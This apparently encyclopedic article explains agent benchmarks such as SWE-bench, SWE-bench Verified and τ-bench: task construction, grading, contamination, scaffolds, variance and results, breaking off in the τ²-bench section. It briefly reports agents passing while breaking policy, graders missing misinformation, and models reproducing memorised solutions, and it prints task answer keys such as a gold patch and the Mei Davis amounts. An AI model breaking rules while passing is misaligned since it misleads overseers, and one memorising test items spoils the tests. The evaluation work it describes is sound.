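# Agent benchmarks built from live tool use and real software repositories: SWE-bench, τ-bench and their successors

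## Static question sets, interactive tasks and refreshed tasks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For earlier language models the tasks were mostly questions: the model read a prompt and wrote one response, and a program marked it. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it uses tools, receives the results and decides what to do next. An agent benchmark tests the agent on a job and checks the finished work. SWE-bench, released in 2023, and τ-bench ("tau-bench"), released in 2024, have both shaped the field. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problem reports in real software projects. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests and has to follow a written company policy.

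### One run, from the first command to the verdict

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a short, complete run on a task from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that when a program supplied the request method as raw bytes, `b'GET'`, the library converted it to the text `"b'GET'"`, and the server returned a 404 error. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, received this report and a copy of the library from before the fix.

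The agent first searched for `sessions.py`, a file mentioned in the bug report, and found two matches. It judged one a leftover from the build process and opened the other. The first 100 of the file's 671 lines did not contain the faulty call, so the agent searched for the function's name, found it on line 428 and jumped there. It inserted a check that decodes bytes into text before the conversion. It then wrote a small script that sent a bytes-style request to a public test site, ran it, got the success code 200, deleted the script and submitted its work. The run took ten commands.

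The environment is the container, database or service that an agent's actions read and change, in this case the code container. The scaffold, or harness, is the software between the model and the environment that supplies the model's prompt, tools, limits and retries. Here the scaffold provided the search and edit commands and showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time. It rejected edits that broke the code's syntax and cut all but the last five observations to one line each. If the run had cost more than $4, the scaffold would have submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

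The grader is the procedure that marks a run as pass or fail based on its end state. SWE-bench's grader applies the agent's patch (a file listing the changed lines) to the original code and runs tests hidden from the agent. To pass, the patch must make certain tests go from failing to passing and keep the rest passing, which the Requests patch did.

That verdict did not depend on the success code that the agent got from its own script. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking example, in which an agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The patch also did not have to match the gold patch, the human-written change that closed the issue in the real project. The project's maintainers had called a helper function already in the library. Yang and colleagues found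 that the two versions behave identically, but noted that ignoring the existing helper could make the code harder to maintain, which the hidden tests do not measure.

A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, needs almost none of this machinery. The model reads a question with four options and gives a letter, and a program compares the letter with an answer key. Every model reads the same text, and a wrong answer to one question has no effect on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, offer a notation that makes the difference exact. They write a run of K steps as

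C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, …, G_K, R_K

where C₁ is the opening prompt, G_k is what the model generates at step k, and R_k is the environment's reply. At each step the model reads everything to the left. An exam question consists of C₁ and G₁ and stops there. In an agent run, from the second step onwards, the model reads text that its own earlier actions helped to produce, so two models that start the same task soon face different inputs.

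### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Researchers use "static" and "dynamic" for two unrelated distinctions between benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) contrasts agent benchmarks with static ones, in which a single response answers a single prompt. By that definition, SWE-bench is not static, but *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) calls it static because its tasks had not changed since release. This section calls a benchmark interactive if what the agent sees next depends on what it did. A benchmark is refreshed if its maintainers add newly created tasks on a schedule, and frozen if its tasks stay the same after release. Some interactive benchmarks are refreshed and others are frozen, and the same is true of non-interactive ones.

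| | Frozen task set | Refreshed task set |
|---|---|---|
| One response per task | Multiple-choice exam such as MMLU | LiveCodeBench |
| Interactive | SWE-bench, τ-bench | SWE-bench-Live |

The reason to refresh a benchmark is that a model's training data may contain older tasks or their solutions. Tasks written after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data includes little or no material, should be new to it.

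*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and tags each problem with its contest date. A model's score counts only problems released after its training cutoff, or after the model's release if the developer has published no cutoff. By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, with an average of 17 tests each.

Jain and colleagues plotted scores by the month problems were released and found steep drops on LeetCode problems after August 2023 for DeepSeek's model, October 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and January 2024 for Mistral's Codestral. Prior exposure to the older problems is a likelier explanation than harder contests, which would have lowered all three models' scores in the same month. The first two drops also coincided with DeepSeek's release date and GPT-4o's stated cutoff.

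LiveCodeBench is a forerunner of the refreshed agent benchmarks, though most of it involves no agent. The model writes a program and tests check it. Its most interactive part is a self-repair exercise, in which the model sees a failed program with its error and has one chance to correct it. SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, applied the idea of dated tasks to whole code repositories. It launched with 1,319 tasks from issues created since January 2024, with monthly additions planned. The original SWE-bench paper had already proposed testing models on issues newer than their training data, but its task set stayed fixed.

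### Two cases that strain the distinction

SWE-bench is in the interactive row of the table, but its first experiments involved no interaction. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, used a keyword-based search method called BM25 to pick files that looked relevant. They put those files into a prompt with the issue and asked the model for a patch in one response. The best model, Claude 2, had a resolved rate (the share of tasks on which all hidden tests pass) of 1.96%. Poor search was part of the reason. At one of the prompt sizes they tried, BM25 found none of the files that the gold patch edits for almost half of the tasks. When given exactly the files that the gold patch edits, Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% of tasks.

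Those experiments used the same pass rule that agents later faced. The grader receives only a patch, which doesn't show whether its author explored the code first, so SWE-bench permits interaction without requiring it. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes an approach in between, Agentless, which replaces open-ended exploration with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, and gets competitive results. Whether a score comes from an interactive test depends on the scaffold, so readers need to know which one the testers used.

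τ-bench strains the distinction from the other side. Nobody can attempt it in one shot, because the agent learns what the customer wants only by talking to the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave that part to a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the customer, which works from a private instruction and words its messages afresh each time. The database tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same data always returns the same result. Variation between two conversations comes from the text that the two models generate.

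τ-bench generates new dialogue in each run, but its task list is fixed at 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money. Only one final state of the database counts as correct, however she phrases the request. A model trained on the task file could know that state before the conversation begins, so interaction alone gives little protection against prior exposure.

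### What interaction adds

The most direct gain is that a benchmark can record how an agent recovers from its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues printed a second run, on the code checker Pylint, in which the agent searched for the text `--notes`. The search tool misread the two dashes as a command option and returned an error. The agent repeated the search and got the same error, then dropped the dashes and found the right file. Errors were common in the 2,294 runs on SWE-bench, 51.7% of which contained at least one failed edit. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Current models are far stronger than the one behind these figures, but recovering from mistakes still matters in any long job, and an answer key cannot measure it.

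Interaction also let the same model solve more tasks. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of SWE-bench tasks when it wrote patches in one shot from retrieved files, and 12.47% when it worked as an agent. Part of that difference comes from more computation, since the agent's attempts cost many times as much.

Agent tasks can be solved in many ways. The Requests patch differed from the maintainers' and still passed. A τ-bench agent may look up orders in any sequence, because the grader compares only the final database with the correct one and checks that the replies contain certain facts. Task designers must therefore foresee every acceptable end state. Anthropic reports a case in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where they missed one. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

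An agent's score can also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, ten times per configuration, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. They used two settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten identical attempts at the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One configuration ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the variation. Some remains because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and such differences grow as the agent works, since a different search leads to a different file and perhaps a different repair.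 The variation makes models harder to rank, but it is also useful to measure because anyone who deploys an agent will encounter it too.

### What interaction costs

Scores vary randomly between runs, so detecting a small improvement takes many runs per task. According to the summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies about 9 runs per task to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because the uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

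Ndzomga calculated a median cost of $163 for 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and $22 for τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents under common conditions. At the SWE-bench rate of $3.26 per task, nine runs of all 500 tasks would cost about $14,700 for a single agent, and 36 runs about $58,700. The cost per task ranges from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the project's team left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected a bill of about $20,000. Developers who want to test every change to an agent therefore tend to economise. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, note that the makers of OpenHands, a widely used open scaffold,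 support runs on random samples of 50 or 200 tasks.

Interactive tasks are also harder to reproduce, because an environment can change in more ways than a list of questions. The script in the Requests run contacted a live website, and an outage there could have sent the agent looking for a fault that did not exist. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of one of SWE-bench's harder successors, removes this source of variation by blocking all network traffic except to the model while the agent works. Server speed could still have affected the results, since 78 of the 642 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the 50-minute time limit, although 65 of those passed anyway.

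The remaining difficulty is the scaffold, and the evidence on how much it matters has shifted. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, first with a plain command line and then with their purpose-built commands. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gathered results for later models on SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each.

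| Model | Benchmark | Lowest scaffold | Highest scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | 11.0% | 18.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8% | 63.7% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 64.9% | 72.7% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
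| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Dan and colleagues |

Scaffolds may matter just as much for stronger models. The survey's highest figures come from vendors, so more than the scaffold may have differed, whereas Dan and colleagues held the tasks, time limit and retry rule constant. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solve nearly every task on that benchmark, which leaves little room for a scaffold to change their scores. Inkling's score had more room to change, and it varied by 7.5 points. Scaffolds also changed how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) a model used, even where accuracy stayed the same. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

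Ndzomga used subsets of tasks to predict how agents would perform on full benchmarks, including agents whose scaffolds were not in the data used to make the predictions. The predicted rankings were close to the true ones, but the predicted scores differed substantially from the actual scores. Dan and colleagues now report scores for a "system", which they define as the model, its reasoning-effort setting and the scaffold together, rather than for a model alone.

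## SWE-bench: tasks made from real repositories

SWE-bench takes its problems and tests from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, instead of using ones written for the benchmark. GitHub users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A developer can answer an issue with a pull request, a set of proposed edits that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. If the pull request also adds tests for the fix, it and the issue together supply everything a task needs: a description of the problem, one correct solution and a way to check other solutions.

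### From a closed issue to a task

Jimenez and colleagues started from the most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, because popular projects tend to have better documentation and more tests. They chose 12 projects and downloaded all 93,139 of their pull requests. They then turned pull requests into tasks in five steps.

1. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, if a phrase such as "fixes #24" linked it to an issue, and if it edited a file with a word such as "test" in its path. That left 11,407 candidates.
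2. They used the text of the issue as the problem statement. They left out comments posted after work on the fix began, since these might give the solution away.
3. They split the pull request in two. Edits to test files became the test patch, and all other edits became the gold patch.
4. They restored the repository to its base commit, the version of the code that the developer had started from.
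5. They added the test patch to the old code and ran the test files it touched. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same files again.

The two runs in the last step sort the tests into groups. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes after the gold patch is applied, so it checks whether a patch fixes the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes in both runs, so it checks that a patch has not broken something that used to work. The grader ignores tests that fail after the gold patch.

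Jimenez and colleagues dropped every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test, would not install and run, or produced errors about missing names on its first run. These errors probably mean that the tests call a function the developer created for the fix, whose name an agent could not guess. Years later, OpenAI found at least one task of this type that the filter had missed. The final set had 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 of the tasks, and Flask, a smaller web framework, supplied only 11.

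The fourth step took the most manual work because old code runs only with the right versions of Python and of the libraries it depends on. The team worked these out by hand for each release of each project. Later benchmarks automate this work, which makes it practical to add tasks every month.

The average task has a 195-word issue and a repository of 438,000 lines. The gold patch changes about 33 lines on average, but a few very large patches raise that figure, and the median patch changes about 15 lines in a single function.

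### The pass rule

To grade a patch, the grader restores the base commit, installs the project, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the same test files as before. If F is the task's set of fail-to-pass tests and P its set of pass-to-pass tests, the rule is:

resolved = 1 if every test in F ∪ P runs and passes, and 0 otherwise

A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. If a patch does not apply to the code, the grader tries to repair its formatting, and the task scores 0 if the patch still does not apply.

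SWE-bench gives no partial credit. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 scores the same as an empty patch. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project.

### One task in full: django__django-11451

Django's standard login component, `ModelBackend`, checks usernames and passwords, and a website can install other login components beside it. In 2019, Augustin reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that `ModelBackend` did unnecessary work when a visitor's login details were meant for another component. It received no username or password, but still searched the database for a user with a blank username, which Django does not allow. It then ran the password hasher, a slow function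 that scrambles passwords.

Django runs the password hasher even when a username does not exist, so that an attacker cannot find valid usernames by timing the replies. Augustin concluded that skipping the hasher would not weaken this protection, because different login components already take different amounts of time. The report became ticket 30556 on Django's issue tracker, with a suggested fix.

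OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the gold patch, which adds two lines to the file `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`:

```
+        if username is None or password is None:
+            return
```

These are the lines Augustin had suggested, so an agent finds the solution in the problem statement and only has to put it in the right place. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that suggested fixes are common in the benchmark. Other researchers have called these suggestions leaks, but Brand and Denain disagree because many real projects ask people who report bugs to propose a fix.

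The matching test appears in Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's login tests from a later release. It tries to log in with no details, with only a username and with only a password, and each attempt must make zero database queries and run the hasher zero times. The old code looks up a user on every attempt, so the test fails. With the two new lines, the method returns before the lookup and the test passes. A test is fail-to-pass if, like this one, it fails before the change and passes after it.

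Other tests in the file protect existing behaviour. One checks that the hasher still runs exactly once when someone supplies a full set of details, whether or not the user exists, so a patch that deleted the hashing would fail. Another test logs in a user by email address. The username is blank until the method fills it in from the email, and the gold patch makes its check after that. If an agent put the same two lines at the top of the method, the new test would still pass, but the email test would fail because nobody could log in by email. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2 to reproduce this patch from memory, the model wrote the right lines but put them at the top.

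### The first results, in 2023

In the original experiments, models wrote a patch in one response from retrieved files. Only 43% of the patches from the best model, Claude 2, could be applied to the code, and the rest failed before any test could run. Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% when the prompt limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, although the longer prompts were more likely to include the files that needed editing. Most patches that could be applied but didn't resolve the task failed every fail-to-pass test.

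The models also wrote smaller patches than the developers. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the gold patch edits, its usable patches added or removed about 6 lines on average, compared with about 18 in the gold patches for the same tasks. The developers had often restructured nearby code to prevent related problems, while the models fixed the immediate symptom.

### How OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made Verified

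By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI suspected that some of the rest were impossible. Some issues were too vague to act on, some tests rejected correct solutions, and some environments caused tests to fail whatever the agent did. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how OpenAI and the benchmark's makers screened the tasks.

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then reviewed each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

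The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Screening for these and other faults removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

On the new set, GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%, up from 16% on the full benchmark. An easier mix of tasks could have produced this rise, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores also rose within each difficulty band, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The screening removed some workable tasks too, since the two overall scores imply that GPT-4o resolved about 8% of the removed tasks. OpenAI expected this and chose the strict rule because it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

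The screening left tasks even more unevenly spread across repositories. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), Django accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 46%, compared with 37% of the original benchmark. Only one task from Flask remains in Verified.

### From 33% to 97%

The best reported score on Verified reached 74.9% about a year after its release and 80.9% by February 2026. Progress had slowed by then, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It then stopped reporting results on Verified, citing faulty tests and evidence that models had seen the solutions in training, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, until better tests were ready. Scores on Verified soon rose again, to 93.9% for an Anthropic model and then to 97.0%.

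Developers reported many of these scores using their own scaffolds, so part of the rise may reflect better software around the models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reduces that problem by running nearly every model in the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line for searching, reading and editing files. In these runs, Anthropic's Opus models scored 76.4% (Claude Opus 4.5), 78.2% (4.6), 82.0% (4.7), 88.6% (4.8) and 97.0% (Claude Opus 5, as of September 1, 2026). The last two gains were the largest, so better scaffolds cannot be the main cause of the recent rise.

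Vals AI also divides the scores by the time that the human reviewers thought a developer would need.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
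| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

Most of the recent improvement came on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 already resolved 88% of the shortest tasks but only 40% of those estimated to take a human one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 resolves 90% of that longer group. DeepSeek's model resolves all 45 tasks that reviewers estimated would take more than an hour and fails only on shorter ones, so human working time no longer predicts which tasks it will fail.

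The time bands are rough. The reviewers estimated the times without doing the work, and assumed a developer who could find the solution. Brand and Denain cite a check of six tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix the four tasks in the shortest band, so three ran over the band's limit, though six tasks are too few to correct the estimates. The longer bands do have larger fixes. Gold patches change an average of 5 lines in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band from one to four hours.

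Claude Opus 5 fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, and the next two models are three and four tasks behind. Bjarnason and colleagues measured differences at least this large between identical runs, although they used weaker models. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores no longer separate the best ones. The results still show how far prices have fallen. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 93.0% at about four cents per task, or $20 for the whole set.

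### The same model in different scaffolds

Early models' scores depended heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, which has easier tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 2.7% to 28.3% with no change to the model.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Lite | 2.7% (early file-retrieval scaffold) | 28.3% (CodeR) | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | Verified | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
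| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% (Brand and Denain's own set-up) | 57.6% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-5.5 | Verified | 76.2% (Factory) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | Vals AI |

DeepSeek reported the higher figure for its own model, so other conditions may have differed. Brand and Denain found that, in their set-up, some models often failed to call tools correctly, and a failed call could end the run. This would explain much of the gap. Developers train their models to work with particular tools, so a model in an unfamiliar scaffold can fail even if it has the programming skill to solve the task.

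Surprisingly, the newer models scored highest with the simplest scaffold, a plain command line. GPT-4 Turbo had done better with purpose-built commands. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with a plain command line and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's product, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Codex and Claude Code may have scored lower because they did less work. GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes and $1.36 per task in mini-SWE-agent, compared with less than two minutes and $0.65 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 per task in mini-SWE-agent and $0.67 in Claude Code. A customer who pays for each task might reasonably prefer the cheaper product despite its lower score.

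For the models of 2026, performance on Verified depends more on the model than on the scaffold, although Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that the scaffold mattered as much as the model. In Vals AI's runs with mini-SWE-agent, the best and worst models differ by 89 points, while switching scaffolds changed GPT-5.5's score by about six. The scaffold can still decide the order of models of similar strength. GPT-5.5 ranks 19th on Vals AI's list with mini-SWE-agent, 37th with Codex and 41st with Factory, another coding product.

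Other conditions also change scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly after the research group upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested its main models. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that run unreliably on its computers. Such omissions have been common. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. Omitting 16 tasks could shift a score by 3.2 points at most, and Epoch AI found a difference of only 0.1 points for GPT-5 Mini. Such shifts were negligible when models' scores were far apart, but Claude Opus 5 now fails fewer than 16 tasks.

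### Other languages, images and what comes next

Every task in SWE-bench and Verified is in Python, so other benchmarks apply the same procedure to other languages. According to the SWE-bench website, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. It draws on more than three times as many repositories as Verified but has fewer tasks. Multi-SWE-bench, a separate benchmark from ByteDance, covers seven languages other than Python, including Java, Rust and C++.

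The 480 tasks in SWE-bench Multimodal come from issues that include visual material, such as a screenshot of an incorrectly drawn chart. A model that reads only text misses part of the evidence in these issues. Jimenez and colleagues found images in only 2% of tasks in the original SWE-bench, but in 32% of those from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts.

When the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 93.9%, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the benchmark was saturated and that every benchmark eventually reaches that point. Press added that models with lower scores still had room to improve on it, and that SWE-bench Multilingual and Multimodal were not yet saturated.

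The SWE-bench team has released two successors that do not start from closed issues. CodeClash, from November 2025, gives a model a goal instead of a task, so the model has to decide what to change in the code. ProgramBench, from May 2026, requires models to build substantial software from scratch. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists ProgramBench among three strong candidates to replace the SWE-bench family. Both successors give up the main convenience of SWE-bench, which is that a merged pull request comes with a known solution and tests written by the project's developers.

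## τ-bench: customer-service tasks with tools and rules

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for other businesses, created τ-bench (short for "tool-agent-user") to test agents on customer-service tasks. The agent learns what the customer wants one message at a time, it has to apply rules that the customer has probably never read, and many of its actions are final. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the agent receives the whole problem at the start and can revise a bad edit repeatedly before submitting.

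### The four parts of a domain

Yao and colleagues call each simulated business a domain. They made two, an online shop and an airline, and built each from the same four parts:

- The database holds the records of the business. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
- The tools are Python functions, and they give the agent its only access to the database. A retail agent has seven that change records, for instance by returning items from a delivered order, and eight that do not, such as a calculator.
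- The policy is a document in the agent's prompt that sets out procedures and restrictions.
- Each task pairs a private instruction for the user simulator with an answer key, which lists the correct changes to the database and any facts the agent must tell the customer.

The tools enforce some of the policy. If an agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, it gets an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself. An airline passenger's free baggage allowance varies with membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The agent can therefore get the rule wrong, as a human employee often could.

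During a task the agent can take two kinds of step, which Yao and colleagues write as follows:

tool call: (s_db, a_db) → (s′_db, o_db)

message to the customer: (s_user, a_user) → (s′_user, o_user)

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, s′ is the new state and o is what the agent gets back. Tool calls are deterministic. For a message, the state is the private instruction plus the conversation so far, and the simulator samples its reply from a language model, so the same message can get different replies. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The conversation ends when the simulator sends a stop signal, and the original experiments also limited the agent to 30 actions.

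### Mei Davis's order

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her private instruction is to make both requests together and ask how much each would save her, even though she may get only one. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

Under the shop's policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she has to choose. A successful agent finds her account, opens the order and sees that the bottle cost $54.04. It looks up the cheapest bed and chair and calculates that the exchange would save $41.64. It tells her both amounts, gets her agreement and files the return. The only database change in the answer key is a call to the return tool that specifies her order, the water bottle and her credit card.

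The agent cannot switch between a return and an exchange after filing one. Filing a return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the exchange tool accepts only orders marked "delivered".

The grader then calculates a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The grader multiplies two factors. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key produces, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact, and 0 otherwise. An agent that files the right return but never mentions the $41.64 therefore scores 0.

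The second factor is a text search for "54.04" and "41.64", so an agent that rounded the first amount to "about $54" would fail. The search would still succeed if the agent misinformed the customer by matching the two amounts to the wrong options.

### Why each task has one correct ending

Judging a real service conversation usually takes a customer to say whether the problem is solved and an expert to say whether the employee followed the rules. To have a program do this instead, Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one final state of the database, which the program can check without interpreting anything.

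Tasks are slow to write because the customer's instructions must be unambiguous. If an instruction omits the customer's preferred payment method, for example, the simulator may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and an agent that handles both runs correctly will be marked wrong on one of them. Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity they found. They repeated this until they found no more. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those it rarely or never completed. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one model's agent may have introduced some bias.

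The requirement also limits what the benchmark can cover. Every day, shops serve customers who would be happy with any of three replacement lamps, but such a request makes a poor τ-bench task.

### Passes that hide a broken rule

The final database does not show how the agent reached it, so Yao and colleagues say r = 1 is necessary for success but may not be sufficient. In their example, an agent files the right return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement. This breaks the policy but leaves the database the same as if the customer had agreed.

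An agent can also pass without following the policy by guessing well. To test for this, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's prompt and ran the tasks again. In retail, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes required only common sense and reasonable use of the tools. In the airline domain, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell by 22.4 points to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 1.2 points there, which suggests that it had made little use of the airline's rules when it had them. Retail scores from that period are therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written policy, and airline scores are better evidence.

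*Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), reports compliance with the rules separately from task success. Choosing an agent on task success alone can mean choosing one that breaks more rules. One agent completed 42.0% of tasks and had a compliance score of 0.89 out of 1, while another completed 52.8% but scored 0.81.

### The results in 2024

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, and it failed most airline tasks.

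| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8% | 14.4% |

These are averages over single attempts, and GPT-4o's chance of completing the same retail task eight times in a row was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o. They attributed 36 failures to the agent and four to mistakes in the instructions, which they corrected. In just over half of the 36, the agent chose a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information. In one run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably powered by a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the only lamp in stock that matched.

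In another quarter of the failures, the agent made the wrong decision, often because it overlooked a rule. Under the shop's policy, agents must collect every item a customer wants to exchange before calling the exchange tool, because the tool works only once per order. When a customer asked to exchange "a couple of items", GPT-4o exchanged the first one immediately, so it could not exchange the second. The simulated customer had agreed to this but, like most real customers, did not know the rule.

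In the remaining failures, the agent completed only part of the task. In one, a customer wanted to correct a wrong address on all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one order.

### τ²-bench: a customer who can act

The customer in τ-bench can only talk, which is enough for a refund, but a customer whose phone has no signal has to operate the phone themselves because the support agent can't. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent has 13, for looking up customers and changing their phone plans. The simulated customer has 30, half for checking a simulated phone and half for changing its settings.

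Suppose a customer reports that mobile data is not working. The agent can see from the company's records that the account is in order, but it cannot see that the phone is in airplane mode, so it has to ask the customer to look at the status bar. The simulator calls a tool that reads the phone and reports the result. The agent then asks the customer to turn airplane mode off, and the simulator calls another tool to do so. Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a standard mathematical model of several parties who act on a shared world while each sees only part of it. Here, that world consists of the company's database, the phone and the conversation so far.

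They also changed how tasks are made. Instead of writing each by hand, they wrote small faults, each with three kinds of function:

| Function | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Creates the fault | `set_airplane_mode(True)` |
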